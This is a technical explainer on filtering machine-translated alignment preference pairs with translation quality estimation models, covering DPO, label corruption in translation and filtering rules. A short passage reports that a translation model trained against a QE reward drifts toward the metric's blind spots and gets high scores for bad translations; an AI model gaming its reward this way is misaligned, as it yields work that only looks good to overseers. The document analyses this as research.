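# Filtering translated alignment data with machine translation quality estimation

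## Translated preference data and the need to filter it

Alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model (LLM), which has already learned to predict text, so that it gives answers people find helpful and safe. Much of the data for this stage consists of comparisons between a better and a worse answer, and several of the best-known public collections exist only in English. Developers who want to align a model in Hindi, Hebrew or Swahili therefore often machine-translate English comparisons and train on the output. In some of the translated comparisons, the answer that was better in English is no longer better. Quality estimation (QE), a technique from machine translation research, predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. QE is a natural candidate for finding these damaged comparisons, but it is unclear whether it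 can, because it scores the quality of a translation and not whether the better answer is still better.

### What a preference pair teaches a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt; the chosen response recommends cold water and the rejected one recommends ironing the stain dry. Either a person or another model can judge the responses. GPT-4 rated those in the English collection UltraFeedback, while the developers of HelpSteer relied on human annotators, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) recounts. The label records only which response was preferred, not the preference margin, meaning how much better the chosen response is.

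One way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r$ for the reward:

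$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, about 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on their difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the LLM to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

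Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best LLM under that drift penalty has a known formula, and Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around so that the reward appears as a function of the LLM itself. An awkward normalising term remains, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left is a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

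$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the LLM in training assigns to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. $\hat r$ is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. Lowering the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down.

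Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so the pairs that the LLM currently ranks contrary to their labels have the most influence. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate, but the weighting also gives mislabelled pairs more influence once the LLM has learned to rank responses correctly. Suppose that sound pairs have taught an LLM to separate good responses from bad ones by an implicit reward gap of 2. Another sound pair with this gap then has a weight of about 0.12, while a pair with its labels swapped has a weight of about 0.88, more than seven times as much. The loss also ignores how large the original margin between the two responses was, so if they have become equally good, DPO still pushes one up and the other down.

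DPO is still commonly used. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports more than 200,000 preference pairs for its DPO stage and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the earlier open-weight models trained with DPO.

### Why developers translate English pairs

The most obvious reason to translate preference data is that English collections are easy to download and little else is available. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent in many languages", and collecting it from human annotators is slow and expensive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Nectar, three standard general-purpose collections, contain only English samples. Researchers have built multilingual sets, but *CAPO* (2025) reports that the ones it surveyed had not been released.

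These languages are usually called "low-resource", which refers to how much data they have, not how many speakers. Meta AI gives the example of Lingala, which has 45 million speakers and around 3,260 Wikipedia articles, while Swedish has 10 million speakers and more than 2.5 million articles. In machine translation, the term has a numerical definition. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, call a language low-resource if it has fewer than one million publicly available translated sentences. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, keep that threshold and call a language extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000 translated documents, most of them single sentences. They saw translation quality shift at both thresholds, though they call the definition "somewhat arbitrary". People who train LLMs use the term more loosely. Shmidman,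 Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, call Hebrew low-resource despite having assembled roughly 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of it.

Developers can translate the data with either of two kinds of system. One kind is the dedicated translation system, such as Google Translate or NLLB-200, the model from *No Language Left Behind*, which covers about 200 languages. NLLB-200 is not well suited to alignment data. Its model card describes single-sentence translation, advises against using it for whole documents, and warns that quality may fall on inputs longer than 512 tokens, the maximum length used in its training. Many chatbot responses are longer than that, and translating them one sentence at a time loses the connections between sentences.

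An LLM can translate a whole response at once and follow instructions about what to leave untranslated. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to translate data into Hindi, telling it to translate the prose and keep code, web addresses, mathematical symbols and formatted data unchanged. However, LLMs often refuse to translate harmful text, and alignment data needs some of it because models learn from it what to decline. Paul and colleagues therefore ran a safety classifier first and sent the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, to Google Cloud Translation, which does not refuse.

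Whichever system developers pick, it has to translate into the target language, which is harder than translating out of it. Alastruey and colleagues tested translation between English and about 1,560 languages and found that many models can interpret a poorly supported language but can't produce it faithfully. Developers turn to translation because they lack data in the target language, and the same shortage makes the translations worse.

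### Carrying the label across

Developers translate each prompt along with its chosen and rejected responses. They keep the English label, so the translation of the chosen response is still labelled as chosen. They then filter out the examples that look bad and train on the rest, often mixed with the English originals.

Recent projects follow this outline at very different scales. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, had gpt-5-chat translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and kept the chosen and rejected labels from the English data. Shmidman and colleagues sampled 150,000 English pairs from a public collection and translated them into Hebrew with their own 24-billion-parameter base model. Paul and colleagues started with 200,000 pairs for their DPO stage and filtered strictly, keeping 100,000 of the pairs translated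 by Llama and 80,000 of those translated by Google.

Carrying the label over costs nothing and takes no time, which makes it easy to overlook that it rests on an assumption. The English label is evidence about English text. For it to hold in Hindi, the translated chosen response must still be better than the translated rejected one, as an answer to the translated prompt. In the terms of the Bradley-Terry model, let $m$ be the English margin $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the amounts of quality that the chosen and the rejected response lose in translation. The margin after translation is

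$$m' = m - (d_w - d_l)$$

and the label survives only while $m'$ stays above zero. A pair is corrupted if translation has pushed $m'$ to zero or below, so that the margin has vanished or the label points the wrong way. This is a simplification, since a mistranslated prompt changes what both responses ought to be answering. It does show why poor translation and corruption are different things. Clumsy phrasing that costs both responses equally leaves the label intact, however bad the text reads, while a single wrong word in the chosen response can be enough if the English margin was small.

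Developers sometimes take precautions when they suspect that a label or an instruction will not survive translation. Shmidman and colleagues left one set of instruction-following examples (ordinary training conversations, not preference pairs) in English because it contained demands such as answering in all capitals, which Hebrew script does not have. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test set for reward models into 23 languages with Google Translate and kept the English labels. They had people check the translations and remove prompts with several errors or with concepts peculiar to English. Even on the cleaned set, no reward model made the same choices in other languages as in English. This difference doesn't show how many labels became wrong in translation, because a reward model may process Indonesian, for example, less well than English.

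Labelling after translation avoids the assumption. Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages with an NLLB model and then collected two new responses to each. One LLM answered in English and its answer was machine-translated, while a more multilingual LLM answered directly in the target language. A reward model then compared the two responses and ranked the translated one as worse in 91% of cases, though part of that gap is presumably due to the weaker model behind those answers rather than the translation. This approach relies instead on the reward model judging responses well in each language. Dang and colleagues found that it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average over 23 languages, but this figure doesn't measure agreement with native speakers.

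Developers who keep the English labels depend heavily on the filter. A QE model scores each translated text using only the source and the translation. CometKiwi, which *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) outlines, was trained to do this on human ratings of translations. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to rate a translation or to choose between two responses. In native annotation, native speakers read the text in the target language and supply the labels themselves.

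Native speakers and LLM judges can both check whether the chosen response is still better than the rejected one after translation. A QE model cannot do this, because its input is one source text and one translation, never the two competing responses together. However, it needs neither annotators nor a large model to judge the content. No published experiment seems to have planted known corruptions in translated preference pairs and counted how many of them QE flags, so the evidence for using QE has to come from measurements on related tasks.

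### A different use of quality estimation

Other research uses QE, preference pairs and DPO together to train better translation models. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, had two LLMs translate the same English articles into Slovene. They first identified obvious failures, such as output in the wrong language, and then scored the remaining translations with CometKiwi. If the scores for two translations of an article differed by more than 0.05, the higher-scoring one became the chosen response and the other the rejected response. These pairs made up 55% of a dataset of about 35,000, which they used to train one of the two LLMs with DPO. *CAPO* also builds preference pairs from translations, but its chosen response is a translation corrected by a human editor, and its rejected response is the raw machine output.

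In this work, the prompt is a request to translate, both responses are translations of the same text, and QE creates the preference label. In filtering, the prompt can be about anything, the label comes from the English data, and QE is used only to decide whether each text was translated well enough to keep. *M-REWARDBENCH* contains both kinds of pair. Most of its pairs are translated from English and cover chat, safety and reasoning, while a separate set of 800 pairs tests how reward models choose between two translations of the same source.

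A QE model that reliably picks the better of two Slovene translations of an article will not necessarily work well as a filter. Picking the better translation only requires comparing scores for the same source text. A filter has to compare scores across unrelated texts, such as a recipe and a page of legal advice, and decide which fall below a threshold.

The failures of QE models as rewards also carry over only partly to filtering. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which QE models supply part of the reward for a translation model. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents how such rewards can fail when the QE model, MetricX, has blind spots and the translation model drifts towards them during training, getting high scores for bad translations. Filtering a finished set of translations doesn't cause this drift, because the translation model never learns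 from the score. But the filter will still pass any corrupted pair that already falls into a blind spot.

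## How translation corrupts a preference pair

Section 1 expressed the margin after translation in terms of the quality that each response loses. Translation occasionally improves a response, so it is more general to work with changes in value:

$$m' = m + \Delta_w - \Delta_l$$

As before, $m$ is the margin in English and $m'$ is the margin after translation. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the value of the chosen and rejected responses, and a loss is a negative change.

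Take an invented pair whose chosen response is worth 7 points out of 10 and whose rejected response is worth 5.

| Effect of translation | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English original) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Both responses lose 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The chosen response loses 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The chosen response loses 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The rejected response loses 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

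If the chosen response is two points better than the rejected one in English, a translation that lowers both by one point leaves the margin unchanged, but one that lowers only the chosen response by two points erases it. Damage to only the rejected response widens the margin, so the label is more likely to stay correct. However, a model trained on that pair learns partly to avoid garbled text and only partly the preference in the English pair.

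In a whole dataset the changes differ from pair to pair. Suppose that both changes have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, that their correlation is $\rho$, and that they follow a normal distribution. Translation then corrupts the following share of the pairs with an English margin of $m$:

$$P(m' \le 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{-m}{s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 1$ and unrelated changes ($\rho = 0$), about 8% of the pairs with a margin of 2 end up corrupted, and about 36% of those with a margin of 0.5. The changes are probably related in practice, since a translator that stumbles over a technical term will stumble over it in both responses. With $\rho = 0.8$ the shares fall to less than 0.1% and about 21%. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern doesn't depend on them: pairs with small English margins are the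 ones at risk.

The assumption of equal averages may also fail, because longer texts give a translator more chances to make errors. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) translated an English safety dataset into 16 languages and used GPT-4o to grade some of the output. GPT-4o graded NLLB's Spanish translations as entirely correct for 83% of the user prompts but only 50% of the model responses. For Chinese, the figures were 37% and 9%. The responses presumably did worse because they are mostly longer. If the chosen responses in a collection tend to be longer than the rejected ones, translation would therefore lower the margin on average.

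### Good translations with wrong labels

Translation quality and the state of the label can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Label still right | Label wrong or margin gone |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | Cold water against ironing for a wine stain, both in natural Hindi. A filter for translation quality correctly keeps the pair. | Rhymes for "Moon", with every word translated accurately. The filter keeps the pair by mistake. |
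| Bad translation | The same advice about the stain, equally clumsy in both responses. The filter discards a usable pair. | The chosen response is gibberish and the rejected one is readable. The filter correctly discards the pair. |

A developer wants to separate the columns of this table, but a translation quality score separates the rows. The filter helps more when more of the pairs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Even a perfectly accurate score would let through the pairs in the top right cell.

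RewardBench, the English test set behind M-RewardBench, has a prompt that asks for two rhymes for "Moon". The chosen response is "Soon, Loon" and the rejected one is "Clone, June, Nore, Tune". In an accurate Spanish translation, the chosen response gives *pronto* and *colimbo*, neither of which rhymes with *luna*, and about the only advantage it keeps is having the right number of words. Gureja and colleagues removed items like this one when they built M-RewardBench, along with items that depend on English grammar or English characters. In one grammar item, a user wants corrections to a restaurant review with a stray comma after the word "vibes", and the chosen response removes the comma and explains why. A competent translator may well leave the stray comma out of the Spanish sentence, so that the chosen response corrects a mistake that isn't there. One character item asks for an invented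 language whose words mix letters and numbers, such as "IL9op".

Sometimes the target language cannot express the difference between the two responses. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found this in tests of social bias, where each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with a counter-stereotyped one. Google Translate translated 362 English items into seven languages, and in 37 of the 2,534 translations (1.5%) the two contrasted texts became identical, mostly because the target language doesn't mark gender on the pronoun. Swahili, where *yeye* means both "he" and "she", accounted for 14 of the 37. The English set had only 15 items whose texts differed in nothing but a pronoun, so translation into Swahili may have destroyed nearly every contrast of this type. These were not alignment data, but a preference pair whose responses differ only by a pronoun would become identical in the same way,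 and each response could still be flawless Swahili. Developers can find identical responses by comparing the two strings, without estimating translation quality.

In the same study, Kumar measured how strongly ten open models favoured one text over the other in each item. The correlation between the English and translated scores was 0.23. It was still only 0.27 among translations that kept the intended contrast, whereas rewording the items within English gave 0.48. Bad translation therefore explains little of the weak correlation. The scores measure which text a model finds more likely, not which answer is better, so they can't be turned into a rate of wrong labels. They do give reason to doubt that removing bad translations would be enough to restore a model's English preferences.

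### Damage to the prompt and the responses

Conventional translation systems can produce clumsy sentences, but they also often break the code and other fixed elements that Paul and colleagues told their LLM to leave unchanged. JSON is a typical example. Programs look up JSON values by name, so if a translator changes the label "name" to "nombre", a program that looks for "name" finds nothing. Ordinary text can contain fixed markers too. In Kumar's bias tests, "BLANK" marked the gap in a fill-in-the-gap sentence, and Google Translate often rendered it as a word for "empty".

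Damage of this kind can remove the margin even when it affects both responses. Suppose the chosen response is a working program and the rejected one has a subtle bug. If translation breaks the syntax of both, neither runs, and the chosen program loses its advantage. Its quality falls further because it was better to begin with. M-RewardBench leaves out some coding tasks for related reasons. Gureja and colleagues found that machine translation could not handle items about library documentation, Excel functions or Ghostscript (a program for processing print files) well enough.

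The opposite mistake is to leave text in English that should have been translated. A Hindi speaker who asks a question in Hindi has reason to prefer a mediocre Hindi answer to an English one, so leaving the chosen response untranslated can reverse the label. But a filter can't treat all remaining English as an error, because some text, such as code and web addresses, should stay as it is. In the restaurant review example, the pair would have kept its point if the translator had translated the request but left the quoted English sentence, including its comma, unchanged.

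LLM translators can add refusals to the data. Pairs meant to teach safety often have a polite refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. If the translator declines to translate the harmful answer and apologizes instead, its apology becomes the rejected response. Both responses are then refusals, and the pair no longer teaches the model to avoid the harmful answer.

A translation error in the prompt can reverse a label even if both responses are translated perfectly. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's door without a key. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one explains how to do it. If the translation drops the word "neighbour's", the request becomes an ordinary question from someone who may be locked out, and the explanation becomes the better answer. *PolyGuard* warns that mistranslations and invented content can change how toxic or risky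 a text is. That would include softened requests like this one, but the warning gives no count of them. Developers can look for such changes with automatic safety classifiers.

### How often labels survive

The most direct evidence comes from native speakers. Gureja and colleagues showed them a translated prompt with its two responses in random order and asked which response they preferred, both before and after cleaning the data.

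| Language | Agreement with the label before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Translation almost certainly spoils fewer labels than the 13% to 20% suggested by the left column. The team attributes most of the disagreement to annotator error. On safety items, annotators picked a helpful but harmful response where the refusal was the correct answer in the test set. The team talked to the annotators and updated some of the labels. People also disagree about English pairs, and no annotators in the study judged the English originals, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement translation caused. Spanish has the most training data of the three languages and probably the best translations, but it started with the lowest agreement, which makes more sense if the annotators were the main source of disagreement.

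The right column makes raw translations look better than they are, because the team had already removed the items that depend on English and settled some disagreements by discussion. The true rate of corrupted pairs in uncleaned translations is probably somewhere between the two columns, but these figures aren't enough to place it more precisely. The figures also cover languages with far more text than languages such as Lingala.

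Some of the remaining disagreements have nothing to do with wording. Gureja and colleagues give Indonesian examples in which a native speaker's choice differed from the English label. In one, the user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills, and in another, the user asks about herbal remedies for anxiety. Both examples pair a response that refuses with one that gives information. Readers can disagree about which response is better because of their culture or personal judgement, and two English speakers might disagree too.

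*PolyGuard* reports a larger human check on a simpler question. Its labels mark whether a single text is harmful, not which of two responses is better, and it copied them from the English texts to the translations. Three annotators per item rated 50 items in each of the 16 languages. They gave the translations an average of 81.15 out of 100, and labelled both the English source and the translation as harmful or safe. The majority labels for source and translation agreed with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

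With 50 items split about evenly between harmful and safe, one changed label gives an alpha of about 0.96. An average of 0.94 therefore means roughly 3% of labels changed. In Japanese, which had the lowest alpha (0.76), the share was about 12%, or six items. Japanese also had the lowest translation rating, but the other languages show little sign of a link. Dutch had the second-lowest rating, 77.15, and an alpha of 0.96, while Italian had the third-highest rating, 83.21, and an alpha of 0.91. Differences of one or two items are too small to prove anything, but they don't suggest that a language's average translation quality predicts how many of its labels change.

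Corruption is probably more common in preference pairs than this 3%, for two reasons. First, the same people labelled the source and the translation, and someone who has just called a text harmful in English is likely to call its translation harmful too. Different annotators agreed much less, with an alpha of only 0.46. Second, harmfulness is a coarse property that usually survives a poor translation, whereas a preference can depend on a small difference between two decent answers. Kumar and colleagues add that their data don't cover low-resource languages, because no good enough translation and labelling models were available.

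#### Rankings under an LLM judge

An older experiment by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, gives a rough idea of how large the changes in value are. They built preference pairs using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered better in English than in other languages. For a German prompt, the chosen response was the model's English answer, translated into German by the model itself, and the rejected response was the answer it wrote directly in German. To check that the ranking survived translation, they had GPT-4 score the answers to 100 instructions from 0 to 10 and compare 100 pairs per language head to head.

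| Language | Answer written directly | Translated English answer | Head-to-head wins for the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 | 57% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

The English answers scored 9.60 before translation, and translation lowered their scores by between 0.28 points in Spanish and 1.85 in Russian. On average, they still scored higher than the answers they were paired with in every language, and Yang and colleagues conclude that translation preserves the ranking. But the last column shows that in Spanish the translated answer won only 57 of every 100 comparisons, despite leading by almost a full point on average, so a large minority of individual pairs did not have the margin they were supposed to have.

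The direct Japanese answers scored close to zero, so the translations should have won nearly every time, but they won only 79% of the time. GPT-4 accounts for some of the missing wins. The design also departs from usual practice by translating only one response in each pair, so the two responses can't both lose quality in translation.

Translation in the other direction raised scores. Answers that the model translated from the six other languages into English scored 8.03, while direct answers in those six languages averaged only 4.85. This is probably because Llama often answered Japanese and Russian prompts in the wrong language, whereas an answer that ends up in English is in the right language for an English prompt. The gain also suggests that a judge can penalise an answer heavily for being in the wrong language.

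#### Assuming that preferences transfer

Most projects that copy English labels don't state the assumption behind it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, write it down as a formula. Their task was to rate web documents for pretraining, the stage before alignment, and they trained a rater for 17 languages on translated English document pairs. If $P_{A>B}$ is the probability that document $A$ is better than document $B$, they assume that

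$$P_{A^m > B^m} \approx P_{A^{en} > B^{en}}$$

where $en$ marks the English documents and $m$ their translations. They argue that translation can alter tone and phrasing enough to move the score of a single document, but that the order of two documents is sturdier. In the margin model, this amounts to saying that $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are roughly equal and cancel.

They tested this by translating 200 English pairs into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish. GPT-4o judged the texts in both languages, 20 times each, either scoring one document at a time from 1 to 10 or comparing two side by side. The scores for single documents shifted noticeably between languages, especially those between 3 and 6, while the side-by-side judgements barely changed.

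This supports copying labels, but the conditions were favourable. Chen and colleagues chose Arabic and Spanish because the translations into them were good, and told GPT-4o to ignore each text's language. The documents were compared on educational value, which often differs greatly between two random web pages. When combining the English ratings, they also dropped pairs whose scores were nearly equal. Alignment pairs are often closer, since both responses answer the same prompt. Where a collection includes scores as well as labels, developers could likewise drop pairs with small English margins before translating.

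### What a worse translator does to the signal

Translation quality can affect how well a reward model judges a preference pair. Gureja and colleagues translated the same labelled pairs with Google Translate and a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, which is generally the weaker of the two. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the English labels, was 1 to 3 percentage points higher on Google's translations, and the best score was 83.5% with Google Translate against 81.2% with NLLB.

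The effect is larger across a wider range of translators. In *Lost in Translation* (not Kumar's paper, which has the same main title), Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a test for judge models that compare two answers to a question about an image. They translated the questions and answers from English into 24 languages with Gemini-3-Pro, and repeated part of the experiment with two cheaper Gemini models. They rated the translations from all three with CometKiwi, the QE model mentioned in section 1. The accuracy figures are for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge in the study.

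| Translator | CometKiwi score | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.83 | 64.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its lead over chance. Accuracy also varied more across languages. For the smallest judge in the same family, the variance rose from 1.6 to 13.2, which suggests that the weakest translator did much worse in some languages than in others. The ranking of the judges was still the same with all three translators.

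Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean wrong labels, because a judge may also misread a rough translation whose label is still right. Suppose the judge picks the truly better answer 68.8% of the time, whichever translation it reads. It then agrees with a wrong label only 31.2% of the time. Flash-Lite's translation would have to reverse about 28% of the labels, beyond any that Gemini-3-Pro had already reversed, for reversed labels alone to lower accuracy to 58.1%. That seems too many, so a good part of the drop probably comes from the judge's trouble with the text. This is only partly reassuring for a developer who trains on such pairs, because the model being trained has to read the same rough text.

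*MuRating* found much less sensitivity to the translator. Chen and colleagues trained one rater on translations by GPT-4o and another on translations by Qwen3-8B, a weaker translator, and the two raters' scores for new documents correlated at about 0.98 in languages such as German, Arabic and Japanese. But both raters were trained on the same English labels, and any label that no longer fitted the translated text would have skewed both, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

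In the experiment by Laskar and colleagues, the CometKiwi scores rank the three translators correctly but are a poor guide to the size of the damage. Between Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the score fell by only 0.02 and the judge's accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Between Gemini-2.5-Flash and the third translator, the score fell by 0.09 and accuracy by 6.3 points. These figures are also averages over thousands of texts, whereas a filter has to accept or reject each pair individually.

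## How quality estimation scores a translation and decides on a pair

Filtering preference pairs with QE requires a score for each translated text and a rule for keeping or dropping the pair based on those scores. The three families of QE models in common use are CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. All three were trained on human ratings gathered for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions in translating and predicting how people rate translations.

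### One sentence through CometKiwi

Suppose an English response about the wine stain contains the sentence "Rinse the shirt in cold water", and the Spanish translation is *Enjuaga la camisa con agua caliente*, which means "Rinse the shirt in hot water". Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) describe in *CometKiwi* how their model scores a translation.

The software splits both sentences into tokens and joins them into one sequence, with a special marker token at the front. An encoder, a neural network already trained on text in many languages, then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoders in CometKiwi have 24 or 32 layers, and each layer updates a token's vector with information from all the other tokens. Because the English and Spanish tokens are in the same sequence, the model can compare the two sentences word by word, and the vector for *caliente* can reflect its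 clash with "cold".

The next step, pooling, reduces all these vectors to one. CometKiwi takes the marker token's vector from every layer and adds them up with learned weights, some of which can be zero. A regression head, here a small network with two layers, turns the result into a single number:

$$\hat q = f\Big(\lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \beta_\ell \, h_\ell\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the marker token's vector at layer $\ell$, the weights $\beta_\ell$ add up to 1, $\lambda$ is a learned scaling factor, and $f$ is the regression head.

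The model learns to estimate quality mainly from direct assessment (DA), in which a person rates a translation from 0 (useless) to 100 (perfect). Rei and colleagues first trained on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs, and also used human reference translations at this stage. They then continued training on other rated translations, with only the source and the translation as input. Training minimises $\frac{1}{2}(q - \hat q)^2$, where $q$ is the human rating and $\hat q$ is the model's estimate. Some versions also learned to mark each translated word as right or wrong.

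So the score for the hot-water sentence is a guess at how a human rater would mark it. The team's competition entry, a weighted average of six such models, had a rank correlation of 0.572 with human ratings across languages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the entry and the raters put the translations in the same order. A year later, *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reported correlations up to 0.10 higher. A filter built on these scores will still misjudge many individual texts.

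### Error spans and synthetic failures

CometKiwi's single number doesn't show what is wrong with a translation. xCOMET, from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, adds a second output that labels every token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. This follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark each error and its severity. Adjacent error tokens form a span, and the spans give a score between 0 and 1:

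$$q_{\text{MQM}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{c_{\text{minor}} + 5\,c_{\text{major}} + 10\,c_{\text{critical}}}{25}\right)$$

where each $c$ is a number of errors. If xCOMET labels *caliente* as a major error and finds nothing else, the score is 0.80. Five minor errors, such as awkward word choices, also give 0.80, although they leave the advice intact and the hot water reverses it. xCOMET's final score combines this figure with the output of a regression head like CometKiwi's.

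Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET first on about a million DA ratings, then on 176,000 translations with MQM annotations, and finally on about 25,000 especially careful MQM annotations. Severe errors are rare in such data, so the team created some by replacing translations with random sentences or with unrelated sentences on a similar topic, and by repeating short phrases up to ten times.

MetricX, developed at Google, directly predicts an MQM score, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a useless one. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on DA ratings and then on a mixture of MQM and DA ratings. They kept DA ratings in the second stage because the MQM data covered only four language pairs, and training on MQM alone made the model worse at other languages. The model works with or without a reference translation, and its reference-free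 mode is called MetricX-QE.

Juraska and colleagues also added synthetic failures to the training data, including empty translations, random words, fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and translations with the end cut off. They tested how often MetricX-QE scored an intact translation above a damaged copy. Adding the synthetic examples and the extra DA ratings raised this rate from 81% to 97% for translations with missing text, and from 82% to 99% for fluent but unrelated ones. For a missing final punctuation mark, the rate fell from 78% to 69%. The team made the test examples the same way as the training examples, so the high figures may not hold for damage that occurs naturally.

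*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the newest version, MetricX-25. It uses the encoder half of a design based on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and averages the vectors of all tokens into one. The input now names the source and target languages, partly so that the model can detect when text is rightly left untranslated. That could help with the code and web addresses in alignment data, although the team didn't test such data. In comparisons of two German translations of the same English text, the reference-free version agreed with human raters on which was better, or that they tied, 55% of the time, against 53% for MetricX-24.

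Older versions are still in use. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reference-free evaluators, including the 2023 CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24.

### Missing from the input

A QE model takes only one source text and its translation at a time, so a developer must run it three times to check a preference pair: on the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

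As a result, the score for a response doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose a user asks which machine lifts steel beams on a building site, and the chosen response is "A crane." The Spanish translation *Una grulla* is wrong because it means the bird, but a QE model can't detect the error from the response alone. The developer could join the prompt and response into one text before scoring it. This would provide the context for "crane", but the input would be longer and the score would still measure translation quality.

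The QE model's input also omits the competing response and the label, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on every pair in a collection would leave all the QE scores unchanged. At most, a developer can tell from the scores that translation damaged one response more than the other.

### From three scores to a decision

Let $q_p$, $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the scores of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, with higher scores meaning better translations. There are four simple ways to decide whether to keep the pair:

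- **Mean:** keep it if the average of the three scores reaches a threshold.
- **Minimum:** keep it if even the lowest of the three scores reaches a threshold.
- **Gap cap:** keep it if $q_w$ and $q_l$ differ by no more than a set amount.
- **Fixed retention:** rank all pairs, for example by their mean, and keep a set share from the top.

The following scores are invented.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Mean | Minimum | Gap |
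|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing damaged | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| B: chosen response damaged | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| C: both responses clumsy | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| D: rejected response damaged | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
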